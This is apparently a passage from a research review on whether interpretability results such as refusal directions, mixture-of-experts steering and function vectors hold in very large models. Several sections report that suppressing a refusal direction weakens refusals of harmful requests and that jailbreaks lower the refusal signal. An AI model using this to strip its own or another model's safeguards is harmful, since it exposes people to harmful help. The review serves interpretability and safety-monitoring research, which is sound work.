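Llama-3.1-405B very probably has some linear truth direction, since probes still find a usable signal in DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5. There is much less reason to expect that it generalises better than the one at 70B, or that pushing along it changes the output more. The experiment takes fairly little compute. It needs one pass for each of a few thousand short statements, to save the activations over the full stop at a range of layers, and further passes for the intervention. NDIF already serves the model remotely.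 The abstraction claim would fail if "larger than" and "smaller than" statements again separated in opposite directions at every layer, or if a probe trained on cities and their negations could not classify translations at any layer. A low causal effect with good classification would be harder to interpret, because the 13B model had the same combination.

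## Refusal directions and steering in mixture-of-experts models

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests. Refusal is easy to recognise in a model's output and nearly every chat model does it, so researchers can run the same experiment on many models. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, tested 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and claimed that one direction in the residual stream controls refusal in all of them. This is a much broader sample than the three Llama 2 models behind the trend in truth directions. However, all 13 models are dense, whereas most 400B-class open models are mixture-of-experts models, in which an added vector can also change which experts run.

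### One direction in 13 models

The refusal direction is the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Arditi and colleagues computed it at every layer and at several token positions at the end of the prompt, among the template tokens that chat software inserts between the user's text and the reply. At those positions the model has already processed the whole request. Each combination of layer and position gives a different candidate vector, and they chose one per model using separate validation prompts. With five positions, Llama-3.1-8B has 160 candidates and Llama-3.1-405B has 630, so the search in the larger model is more likely to find a vector that does well by luck. A final test on fresh prompts therefore matters more at that size.

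Adding the chosen direction to the stream makes the models refuse harmless requests, and suppressing it weakens their refusals of harmful requests. Both results come from interventions, so they show that the models use the direction.

From size alone, it seems likely that Llama-3.1-405B has a refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues warn that their finding may not hold at greater scale, but their models span a 40-fold range of sizes, and the 405B model is only 5.6 times larger than the biggest of them. Whether the direction exists also matters outside safety training, because a refusal-related gate comes up in the experiments on whether models report concepts injected into their activations.

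### Harmful requests and refused requests

The two sets of prompts differ both in harmfulness and in how the model responds, because it usually refuses the harmful ones and answers the others. A difference in means therefore does not show whether the resulting vector represents that the request is harmful or that the model is about to refuse.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by looking at exceptions, meaning harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They used three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For an activation $h$ at a given layer they computed

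$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}}),$$

where each $\mu$ is the mean activation of a group on which the model behaved as intended. A positive score means that $h$ lies closer to the refused harmful requests.

At the last token of the user's instruction, the exceptions mostly grouped by harmfulness, but at the last template token, just before the reply, they grouped by whether the model went on to refuse. A harmless question that the model wrongly refuses, perhaps about how to kill the lights in a room, would therefore group with harmless prompts at the first position and with refused prompts at the second.

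Zhao and colleagues then steered with a direction taken from each position. They used harmless instructions followed by a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, so the correct answer was "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction pushed the answer towards "Certainly", which is good evidence that this direction affects the model's classification of the request. Steering along the refusal direction still produced "No". This is weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the classification unchanged, because a push towards declining would favour a word like "No" anyway.

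They also report that some jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusal training) reduce the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness signal mostly in place. A detector built on the harmfulness signal matched or outperformed Llama Guard 3 8B, a model trained to flag unsafe content. If the same holds in larger models, a monitor could still recognise a harmful request when refusal training has failed.

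A replication at 405B would have to save activations at both positions. Zhao and colleagues found that steering along the harmfulness direction also makes models refuse, so a team that read only one position could mistake that direction for the refusal direction and wrongly report a replication.

### Several directions with nearly the same effect

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the single direction with a cone, the set of all vectors

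$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_k b_k, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

where the $b_i$ are perpendicular to one another. The researchers trained the $b_i$ by optimisation so that vectors throughout the cone would control refusal, then drew 256 vectors from each cone and tested them. Cones of up to five dimensions worked in every model they tried, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. A line cannot contain five perpendicular vectors, so this contradicts a strict reading of the 2024 claim. But the optimisation looks for any vector with the desired effect, and some of those vectors may be ones that the model never produces on ordinary prompts.

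Directions taken from ordinary prompts also vary. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed one direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. They included refusals of hate speech, help with crime, requests beyond the model's abilities, questions too incomplete to answer, and harmless prompts that the model refuses by mistake. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6 (it is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones), and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. The directions for safety refusals grouped together, separately from those for refusals due to lack of ability or information.

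Steering along any of the 11 directions nonetheless had nearly the same effect in all three models, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters. As the strength rose, refusals of harmful and harmless requests increased in about the same proportion. The wording of the refusals varied by direction, from citing a policy to asking for missing details or deflecting the question.

To explain this, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary,

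$$h \approx b + \sum_j z_j\, d_j,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector and most of the $z_j$ are zero. Each $d_j$ is a feature, and ideally it stands for something a person can name. The researchers ranked features by how much more often they were active on harmful prompts that the model refused than on benign ones that it answered. Many of the top features were common to several kinds of refusal, and a long tail of others belonged to one style or topic.

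A simple model shows how a shared core could produce these results. Suppose that each category's direction, scaled to length one, is

$$v_k = a\,r + \sqrt{1-a^2}\; s_k,$$

where $r$ is common to all categories and the $s_k$ are perpendicular to $r$ and to one another. The cosine between any two categories is then $a^2$. Cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 imply an $a$ between 0.63 and 0.77, so steering along any category's direction delivers roughly two thirds to three quarters of the push to $r$. The $s_k$ could account for the differences in wording. This model cannot explain the nearly perpendicular pairs, for which $a$ would be close to zero, and it may be that more than one route leads to a refusal.

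The effects also look similar partly because the researchers steered so strongly. At the strengths they report, refusal rates were near saturation on both harmful and harmless prompts, so even quite different vectors would appear to have the same effect. The directions themselves may differ because most categories shared a single pool of benign prompts, so a direction for hate speech partly reflects the topic of hate speech. The evidence for this is mixed. Zhao and colleagues found that refusal directions are more similar across risk categories than harmfulness directions are, but all of their categories concern safety.

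A single direction therefore describes steering well but doesn't capture everything that happens when a model refuses. In Joad and colleagues' experiments, refusals of incomplete or unsupported requests depended partly on components outside the direction taken from safety prompts. Whether a test finds a single refusal direction in a 400B-class model will depend on which kinds of refusal it covers.

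### Why a mixture-of-experts model may respond differently

In a dense model, a steering vector changes the input to each feed-forward block, and the same block processes it. In a mixture-of-experts model, the vector also changes the input to the router. Let $R$ be the router's matrix, with one row per expert. For stream vector $h$ the experts' scores are $Rh$, and the router selects the few experts with the highest scores. After steering, the scores are

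$$R(h + \alpha v) = Rh + \alpha R v,$$

so the vector raises or lowers each expert's score by a fixed amount, whatever the token. Suppose three experts score 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8, and the router selects two. If steering shifts the scores by 0, −0.1 and +0.1, the third expert displaces the second. Even when the selection stays the same, the selected experts' weights in the output change, since those also depend on the scores.

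Write $g$ for the original expert weights, $g'$ for the weights after steering, $h' = h + \alpha v$, and $F(x, g) = \sum_e g_e f_e(x)$ for the combined output of the experts on input $x$. The change in that output splits into two parts:

$$F(h', g') - F(h, g) = \underbrace{F(h', g) - F(h, g)}_{\text{direct effect}} + \underbrace{F(h', g') - F(h', g)}_{\text{routing effect}}.$$

The direct effect comes from the same experts processing a changed input, and it is the only effect in a dense model. The routing effect comes from the router choosing different experts. The altered output then feeds into the next layer, where both effects occur again. Steering DeepSeek-V3 halfway through its 61 layers leaves about 30 more layers of routing, so a few early changes of expert could lead to many later ones.

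However, adding a vector $v$ to the residual stream leaves all the router's scores unchanged if $Rv = 0$. Mixtral-8x7B has 8 experts per layer and a stream 4,096 numbers wide, so its router responds to at most 8 dimensions out of 4,096. DeepSeek-V3's router responds to at most 256 out of 7,168, or 3.6%. A random vector would barely disturb either router. A steering vector could disturb them more, because it comes from a contrast between two kinds of prompt, and the router may well use some of the same contrast to assign tokens to experts.

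In *RARE*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested Mixtral with four steering methods developed for dense models and found an average success rate of 9.5%. When they kept the vectors but forced the model to use the experts it would have chosen without steering, the rate rose to 51.8%. Steering's effect on routing therefore cancelled most of its direct effect.

Their other experiments suggest why. They compared routing using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical routing patterns and grows as the patterns differ more. Adding an instruction that induces refusal changed the routing by 0.035 for coding questions and 0.010 for translation questions, far less than switching between coding and translation did. Harmful and benign requests matched for topic and structure differed by 0.10, while random pairs differed by about 0.23. In three models, routing was also more alike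 for a refusal and a compliant answer to the same harmful request than for refusals of two different requests.

Routing thus depends mostly on topic, and a model can switch from answering to refusing while using largely the same experts. If refusing does not require different experts, any rerouting that steering causes is more likely to be damage than part of the mechanism. However, these probes compare ordinary runs, and steering can push the residual stream to values that no ordinary prompt produces.

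Zhang and colleagues used the finding to build a method that removes the part of a steering vector that the router responds to and corrects the drift in some later layers. They tested it on six open mixture-of-experts models, including Mixtral, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Average accuracy on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions, rose from 41.0% to 58.6%. On CounterFact, which tests whether an edit makes a model give a new answer to a factual question, the success rate rose from 16.8% to 96.3%. These gains come from both steering and protecting the routing, so the Mixtral comparison is better evidence for the routing effect itself.

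### Single experts and whole layers

Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, divide the refusal signal differently, between the experts and the rest of the layer. A difference-in-means vector computed on the residual stream mixes the experts' output with everything the attention heads and earlier layers have added. They therefore also computed difference-in-means vectors from each expert's output alone, and compared how well the two kinds of vector steered refusal.

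They used GPT-OSS 20B, Mixtral-8x7B and OLMoE (a 7-billion-parameter research model), each with no system prompt, a short safety instruction and a longer one. The success of the ordinary whole-layer vector counts as 100%. A vector from a single expert reached 78% of that on average when the search could choose its layer and position. At the layer and position of the whole-layer vector, it reached 54%. Combining the vectors of all the selected experts gave 78% and 61%. The averages hide large differences between models, which appear when each model's three system-prompt settings are averaged separately:

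| Model | Experts per token | One expert, free site | One expert, same site | Selected experts, free site | Selected experts, same site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 4 of 32 | 75% | 46% | 69% | 70% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 8 | 72% | 20% | 83% | 36% |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 89% | 97% | 84% | 78% |

Steering a single expert in OLMoE has nearly the same effect as steering the whole layer at the same site, but in Mixtral it has very little effect. OLMoE is the least informative of the three models because it refused least reliably before steering. Values in the "one expert, free site" column can be lower than those in the "same site" column because the free search covered only experts that the router chose at clearly different rates on harmful and harmless prompts.

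The success rate counts only substantive answers, so refusals and damaged text both count as failures. In GPT-OSS 20B, with the single-expert vector at the same site, only 3% of the outputs were refusals, but 59% were neither a refusal nor a real answer. The 46% in the table therefore reflects damaged text more than a missing refusal signal. That model also ran with its weights quantized to 4 bits.

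At the fixed site, the expert vectors recovered 76% of the whole-layer effect without a system prompt, but just under half when the system prompt contained a safety instruction. Marbut and colleagues suggest that the experts hold the refusal behaviour learned in training, while attention heads carry instructions from the system prompt. They did not isolate the attention heads, so this is still a hypothesis.

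They also tested whether routing statistics can identify "safety experts". In Mixtral and OLMoE, experts that the router favoured on harmful or harmless prompts gave no better steering vectors than randomly chosen experts. The favoured experts did better only in GPT-OSS, where routing is spread so evenly that the four selected experts hold 15% of the routing probability, against 12.5% under uniform routing. This fits the finding that routing follows topic, because an expert can run often on harmful prompts without contributing to refusal.

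The two studies seem to disagree about Mixtral. Marbut and colleagues conclude that routing does not hamper steering, since their whole-layer vector succeeded on 77% to 92% of Mixtral's test prompts without protecting the routing. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, unprotected steering succeeded 9.5% of the time. One likely reason is that Marbut and colleagues tested candidate vectors from every layer and position and preferred those that left the model's other predictions intact, which probably eliminated the vectors that disrupt the routing. The studies also differ in their steering methods and in how they judged success. If the search explains the difference, a careful search can avoid the routing effect in Mixtral, which has 8 experts per layer, but this might be harder in a model with 256 experts per layer.

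### Changing only the experts

In a complementary experiment, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026, *What MoE Routing Controls*) changed only the routing, without editing the residual stream directly. They recorded which expert scored highest at each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B when the model processed tokens of a certain kind, such as colons in clock times or words about religion. They then raised those experts' scores while the model processed other text. As a control, they raised the scores of a random set of experts by the same amount.

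Forcing the clock-time experts on a colon in Python code made the model write digits where it would normally have written a type such as "float". Digits made up 79% of the output, compared with 9% without the intervention and 2% when random experts were forced. Forcing the religion experts had a much weaker effect. The researchers had chosen these experts using Chinese words, yet forcing them made English religion words about seven times as probable as forcing random experts did. However, the probability reached only 0.8%, and the generated text hardly changed.

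Athmaram and colleagues attribute the difference to self-reinforcement, in which writing one digit makes another more likely. Forcing the experts on only the first four generated tokens brought the share of digits to 60%. Refusals might work similarly, since a reply that opens with an apology usually goes on to decline. If so, a small routing change at the first token could alter the whole reply. The study did not test refusal, and the similar routing of refusals and compliant answers in *RARE* counts against the idea.

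The forced experts also received a weight of about 0.96, compared with about 0.42 for a naturally top-ranked expert. At 0.42, the religion experts still tripled the probability of religion words relative to the unmodified model, but at 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, the effect disappeared. Removing one naturally selected expert made no reliable difference.

The result most relevant to DeepSeek-V3 comes from DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a much smaller model of similar design, in which forcing the religion experts had no effect. Athmaram and colleagues think this is because V2-Lite splits the work among many small experts and also sends every token through shared ones, so no single expert carries much of a concept. DeepSeek-V3 has the same features, so if they are right, swapping a few experts should matter less there than in Mixtral, and steering should behave more as it does in a dense model.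 This is a guess from one small model, and the four models compared differ in many other ways.

### Sparse autoencoders on DeepSeek-R1

All the models in these refusal studies have well below 200 billion parameters, but researchers have steered DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion. Marbut and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Dahlke, Klagges and others that modified R1's behaviour by intervening on its experts. The company Goodfire steered R1 with sparse autoencoders and found two differences from the models it had steered before.

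Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025) presents two autoencoders, one trained on R1's activations on general reasoning text and the other on mathematics. According to Goodfire, they were the first public ones for a true reasoning model and for any model of that size. The release name, *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37*, suggests that both use the residual stream at layer 37 of 61, a relative depth of about 0.6. Their features include one for backtracking, where the model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. The researchers steer R1 by strengthening one feature while it writes. They demonstrated this with a feature for division while R1 answered "What is 1024 times 2?" and a feature for answering quickly while it answered a question about the meaning of life.

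The first difference is where steering starts. Goodfire usually steers from the first token of a model's response, but this failed on R1. Steering worked only after R1 had written its standard opening, such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English reasoning begins with "Okay,". Goodfire hypothesizes that the opening was so common in training that the model treats it as part of the prompt. As evidence, the researchers report that attention sinks, tokens with unusually strong activations that they normally find at the very start of a response, appeared near the end of this opening. The mix of active features also changed sharply between the prompt with its opening, the reasoning and the final answer.

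The second difference appears at high steering strengths. Steering a feature too strongly usually makes a model fixate on the feature's topic until its text becomes incoherent. With some features, R1 instead returned to its original behaviour and became incoherent only at even higher strengths. Goodfire suggests that reasoning training teaches a model to detect when its internal state is confused and correct course.

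That explanation is speculative, and the post says the team had not yet investigated either effect systematically. Unlike most models people steer, R1 is a reasoning model, a mixture-of-experts model and very large. Strong steering could plausibly send tokens to different experts and weaken the intended effect, although the post doesn't test this. DeepSeek-V3 is the obvious control because it lacks R1's reasoning training. If V3 also reverts to its original behaviour under strong steering, reasoning training is not the cause.

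These experiments do not concern refusal, and the autoencoders were trained on reasoning and mathematics text, so they may contain few refusal features. But Goodfire's first finding matters for refusal experiments, which usually take the direction from the last tokens before the response. If R1 treats the opening of its response as part of the prompt, that position is too early, and an experiment there could find nothing even though R1 has a usable refusal direction a few tokens later. The written reasoning also interferes with steering. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) found that in the small DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the chain of thought reinforces refusal and partly offsets steering unless the model writes it while the steering is active.

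### Measuring both effects at 671 billion parameters

Llama-3.1-405B has no routing effect, so it can test only scale. DeepSeek-V3 would test the architecture. The safest behaviour to measure is the one that Arditi and colleagues induced by adding the direction, refusal of harmless requests. Four conditions separate the two effects:

| | Experts chosen without steering | Experts chosen under steering |
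|---|---|---|
| **Unsteered stream** | baseline | routing effect alone |
| **Steered stream** | direct effect alone | ordinary steering |

In a hypothetical example, the model refuses 2% of harmless requests at baseline, 30% under ordinary steering and 80% when the stream is steered with the choice of experts held fixed. The direction would then work about as well as in a small dense model, but rerouting would be hiding most of its effect, and a team that ran only ordinary steering would report a weak replication. If the rate instead stayed near 2% in every condition, across a range of layers and steering strengths, routing could not explain the direction's failure.

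Once the steered model writes a different word, the unsteered run no longer matches its text. To keep the experts fixed, the experimenter then has to process each new token a second time without steering to learn which experts the model would have chosen. This roughly doubles the computation but requires little storage, since DeepSeek-V3 uses only 464 routed experts per token. In R1, the experiment would also have to begin after the standard opening and include moderate steering strengths, because at high strength the model might already have returned to its original behaviour.

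## Function vectors and in-context learning

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. After "old → young" and "hot → cold", a model will usually continue "tall →" with "short", although the prompt never names the task and no weights change. A function vector makes a model carry out such a task without the examples. Researchers add it to the residual stream, as they do with a refusal direction, but they build it from the outputs of individual attention heads, so they first have to find which heads matter, and Llama-3.1-405B has 16,128 heads.

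### Building a vector for antonyms

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, developed the method on models of 6 to 70 billion parameters. For each task $t$, they took 100 prompts, each with ten example pairs and one new word, and kept to prompts that the model answers correctly. Let $a_{\ell j}(p)$ be the vector that head $j$ of layer $\ell$ adds to the stream at the last token of prompt $p$. Its mean over the set $P_t$ of prompts is

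$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p).$$

Averaging over many antonym prompts removes most of what depends on the particular words and leaves what the head contributes on all of them.

The next step tests whether that contribution matters. A shuffled prompt $\tilde p$ pairs each word with some other word's answer, for example "old → cold" and "hot → young", so the model sees plausible answers but no rule. The experimenter runs the shuffled prompt, patches in one head's mean output from the correct prompts, and records how much the probability of the right answer $y$ rises:

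$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y],$$

where $f(p)[y]$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$ after prompt $p$. Suppose the shuffled prompt ends in "tall" and the model gives "short" a probability of 4%. If patching one head lifts this to 16%, the head's causal indirect effect is 0.12. Most heads would leave the probability near 4%.

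The average indirect effect takes the mean over the shuffled prompts $\tilde P_t$ of each task (25 per task) and then over all tasks $T$:

$$\mathrm{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\frac{1}{|\tilde P_t|}\sum_{\tilde p \in \tilde P_t}\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j}\mid \tilde p).$$

In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, this average covered 18 tasks. The ten heads with the largest effects sat mostly in the early-middle layers and attended mainly to the answers in the examples. Because the ranking covers all tasks together, antonyms and capital cities use the same set of heads $A$, and only the mean outputs differ. Their sum is the function vector:

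$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell, j) \in A} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}.$$

The researchers give the model "tall" without examples, add $v_t$ to the residual stream at the last token about a third of the way through the layers, and check whether the model predicts "short" next.

Antonyms are a good test case because adding a fixed vector to a word's representation cannot produce them. If adding $v$ to the representation $w$ of "tall" gave the representation $w'$ of "short", and adding it again gave "tall", then $w + v = w'$ and $w' + v = w$, so $v$ would have to be zero. The vector must trigger computation in later layers. Todd and colleagues found further evidence for this in Llama 2 70B, where the effect drops sharply if they add the vector after layer 48 of 80.

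### One hidden state instead of many heads

Hendel, Geva and Globerson proposed a simpler alternative, the task vector, in the same year. It involves no search over heads. The experimenter runs a prompt with examples, saves the whole residual stream at one layer $\ell$, and writes it over the stream at the same layer while the model processes a prompt without examples:

$$\text{function vector: } h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v_t, \qquad \text{task vector: } h'_\ell = h_\ell(p).$$

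The strength $\alpha$ is usually 1. For a task vector, only the layer remains to be chosen, and this choice matters a great deal. If the layer is too early, the saved state may not contain the task yet. If it is too late, the replacement overwrites the information the model has computed about the new word, and too few layers remain to recover it.

Todd and colleagues tested a related idea in GPT-J, adding the average hidden state to the residual stream instead of replacing it. On prompts without examples, this raised accuracy across six tasks from 5.5% to 9.5%, while adding the function vector raised it to 57.5%.

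### Results from 6 to 70 billion parameters

Todd and colleagues' main comparison covers three models and six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capital cities, English to French, past tense and plurals. They measure accuracy only on words that the model gets right when given ten examples, so it approximates the share of in-context performance that the vector recovers.

| Model | Parameters | Heads used | Shuffled examples, before → after | No examples, before → after |
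|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 10 of 448 | 39.1% → 90.8% | 5.5% → 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 20 billion | 50 of 2,816 | 32.5% → 90.7% | 6.7% → 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 100 of 5,120 | 52.3% → 96.5% | 8.2% → 83.8% |

The shuffled prompts are the easier test, since the models already score 32 to 52% on them without a function vector. The prompts without examples are more informative. With the vector added, accuracy on them was level from 6 to 20 billion parameters and 27 points higher at 70 billion. Size may not be the reason for the rise, because the 70-billion-parameter model, Llama 2, comes from a different developer and was trained on about 2 trillion tokens, compared with less than half a trillion for each of the other two. Todd and colleagues also tested the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 and describe the results as consistent across sizes, with the strongest effects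 in the largest models.

The vectors also work in text that looks nothing like the prompts they come from. After the words 'The word "x", means', GPT-J produced the antonym 1.5% of the time, and 55.2% with the antonym vector. Some vectors can even be combined. Given a list of countries, a sum of three vectors,

$$v_{\text{last capital}} = v_{\text{first capital}} + v_{\text{last item}} - v_{\text{first item}},$$

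made GPT-J name the capital of the last country in 60% of cases, against 15% for a vector extracted directly from examples of that task and 32% for the examples themselves. The same construction for antonyms reached only 7%, so this isn't a general rule.

### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Function vectors were not the first explanation of in-context learning. Earlier work credited induction heads, which look for a previous occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. After "Mary Smith … Mary", an induction head attends to "Smith" and makes it more likely to come next. The simplest way to find such heads is to give the model 50 random tokens $r_1 \dots r_{50}$, repeat the sequence as $r'_1 \dots r'_{50}$, and add up the attention that each head pays to the token that came next the first time:

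$$S_I = \sum_{i=1}^{50} A_{r'_i \to r_{i+1}}.$$

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models: seven Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four GPT-2 models from 117 million to 1.6 billion, and Llama 2 7B. Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% of heads on each score. The two sets did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the others. But heads in one set usually ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other score, so a careless experiment could easily attribute the effects of one kind to the other.

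In their main experiment, Yin and Steinhardt switched heads off by replacing each head's output with its average over the tasks, then measured accuracy on prompts with ten examples. To separate the effects of the two kinds of head, they removed induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and vice versa. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads this way did about as little damage as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still hurt accuracy substantially. They ran this test on 19 tasks that they had not used to identify the heads.

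The two kinds of head mattered about equally in the 70-million-parameter model, and the gap between them widened with model size. This is one of the few findings on in-context learning with a trend across sizes, and it suggests that function-vector heads should dominate in a 400B-class model too. However, the trend covers a hundredfold range that ends at 7 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-405B is 58 times larger than that. The head scores show no clear trend with size. Pythia 1B and 1.4B had the strongest individual function-vector heads, and Llama 2 7B had weak ones.

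Yin and Steinhardt suggest that strong function-vector heads need a large head dimension (the number of values each head works with internally) relative to the size of the model. If so, function vectors should be weak in Llama-3.1-405B, where each head has 128 dimensions, the same as in the 8B version. Llama 2 70B is some evidence against this, because its heads also have 128 dimensions, yet its function vectors worked better than those of GPT-J, whose heads have 256. Individual heads could still have less effect as models grow, while the sum over a hundred of them stays strong.

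Earlier studies reached a different conclusion partly because they measured how much a model gains from a longer context, by comparing how well it predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew. A team that repeats either experiment at 405B therefore has to say which of the two abilities it means by in-context learning.

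In the Pythia models, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Several heads started as induction heads and later became function-vector heads, but none changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps the model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

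### Thirty-six models, three methods

The original studies of function vectors and task vectors used few models. *Steering off Course* (Queiroz Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested both on 36 models from 14 families, including Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma, OLMo and Pythia, with 1.5 to roughly 70 billion parameters. The tasks were antonyms, past tense, capital cities and translation to and from English.

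To find the best settings, they tried every layer, eight strengths from 0.5 to 64, and up to eight head counts from 2 to 1,024 for each function vector. For task vectors, they tried every layer. The table gives the share of model and task combinations in which the best setting recovered a given fraction of the accuracy the model reaches with five examples.

| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
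|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, full search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Even after the full search, almost a quarter of the combinations stayed below half of the five-example accuracy. These accuracies are probably overestimates, because the researchers picked the best of thousands of settings using the same 50 test words they used to report the score.

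Models of similar size needed very different numbers of heads. For capital cities, GPT-J needed only 2 of its 448 heads to come close to its best performance. Mistral-v0.3 7B showed no effect until the vector included 128 of its 1,024 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the total. This hardly fits the idea that a small group of heads performs the task. Translation from English was hard in many models and usually needed more heads than the other tasks. Instruction-tuned models did better than their base versions with function vectors but worse with task vectors.

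Model size explains little about which models fail. Function vectors worked especially badly on Gemma 2 27B but well on much smaller models. Task vectors are the exception, since they worked decently on all seven models with 13 billion parameters or more. Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues also compared the number of layers and heads, vocabulary, context length and other design features, and found no pattern that explains the failures.

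The third method, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual. It computes a prediction from each layer by applying the model's output matrix $W_U$ to the residual stream $h_\ell$ as if that layer were the last, $q_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(h_\ell W_U)$. It then picks the earlier layer $P$ whose prediction differs most from the final layer $L$'s, and scores each sufficiently likely token by $\log(q_L/q_P)$. This rewards tokens that gain probability late, on the assumption that the model adds factual knowledge in its later layers. Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa on ten models, using TruthfulQA and FACTOR, which tests whether a model prefers the true continuation of a news text.

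| Model | TruthfulQA, plain | TruthfulQA, DoLa | FACTOR, plain | FACTOR, DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 0.26 | 0.32 | 58% | 63% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.23 | 0.26 | 51% | 48% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 72% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.32 | 0.32 | 76% | 76% |
| Mistral-v0.1 7B | 0.32 | 0.32 | 76% | 76% |
| OLMo 7B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 67% | 67% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 69% | 68% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.37 | 0.34 | 83% | 82% |
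| Llama 3 70B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 85% | 86% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.44 | 0.39 | 82% | 82% |

Only Llama 1 7B clearly improved on both tests, and the original DoLa study had reported results only on Llama 1. Part of the original gain came from a scoring error that favoured longer answers. When Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues added a constant to the plain model's scores, which introduces the same bias, Llama 1 7B reached 0.32 on TruthfulQA without any contrast between layers. They think DoLa fails elsewhere because correct and incorrect answers start to gain probability at the same layer, so an early layer gives little information about which one is true.

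DoLa fails on Llama 2 7B, so finding no benefit on Llama-3.1-405B would not by itself show that it doesn't scale, though someone who had otherwise tested only Llama 1 7B would naturally conclude that. The same caution applies to function vectors. With default settings, 80% of the combinations in smaller models miss the 90% mark, so a single failed task at 405B would be weak evidence that function vectors stop working at that size. Even if size made every task fail, one failure would favour that explanation over the 405B model behaving like smaller ones by only 1 to 0.8, or by 1 to 0.48 after a full search.

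A convincing result would need many tasks and the same search on the smaller Llama 3.1 models. The smaller-model half of that comparison already exists, since the 36 models include the 8B and 70B versions.

### Which heads, and where to add them

Some of the failures may come from the method rather than the models. In *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026) varied how attention heads are chosen and where the vector is inserted. They tested Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B on prompts that gave an instruction, such as "Find the antonym", instead of examples.

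Their alternative way of choosing heads is layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the model's answer and distributes credit for it backwards through the network. A head scores highly if much of this credit passes through its attention to the words that define the task, such as "country" in "Predict the country of the capital city". Heads chosen this way gave higher accuracy than those chosen by average indirect effect in every comparison, by up to 19 percentage points. The two methods picked mostly different heads, so which heads count as a model's "function-vector heads" depends partly on the selection method.

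The advantage of relevance propagation largely disappeared when Pham and colleagues chose separate heads for each task, which points to a weakness in averaging over tasks. A head with an effect of 0.12 on translation and none on 17 other tasks averages below 0.007, so it would rank below a head with an effect of 0.01 on all 18. This may matter little for GPT-J because, in Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues' maps, a few common heads serve all its tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, the important heads vary from task to task. If they do so across the whole Llama-3.1 family, a replication on Llama-3.1-405B should rank heads for each task separately.

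Accuracy also depends on where the vector is injected. The standard method adds up outputs from heads in several layers and inserts the sum at one layer, so some of the information arrives earlier or later than it normally would. Pham and colleagues instead returned each head's mean output to the layer it came from. This improved accuracy by up to 16 points, with gains in every model and with both ways of choosing heads, and it removes the need to search for the best layer. Todd and colleagues had defended the single injection with evidence that swapping neighbouring layers has little effect. In a model with 126 layers, the relevant heads could be much further apart than that evidence covers.

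### Vectors that score well on the wrong task

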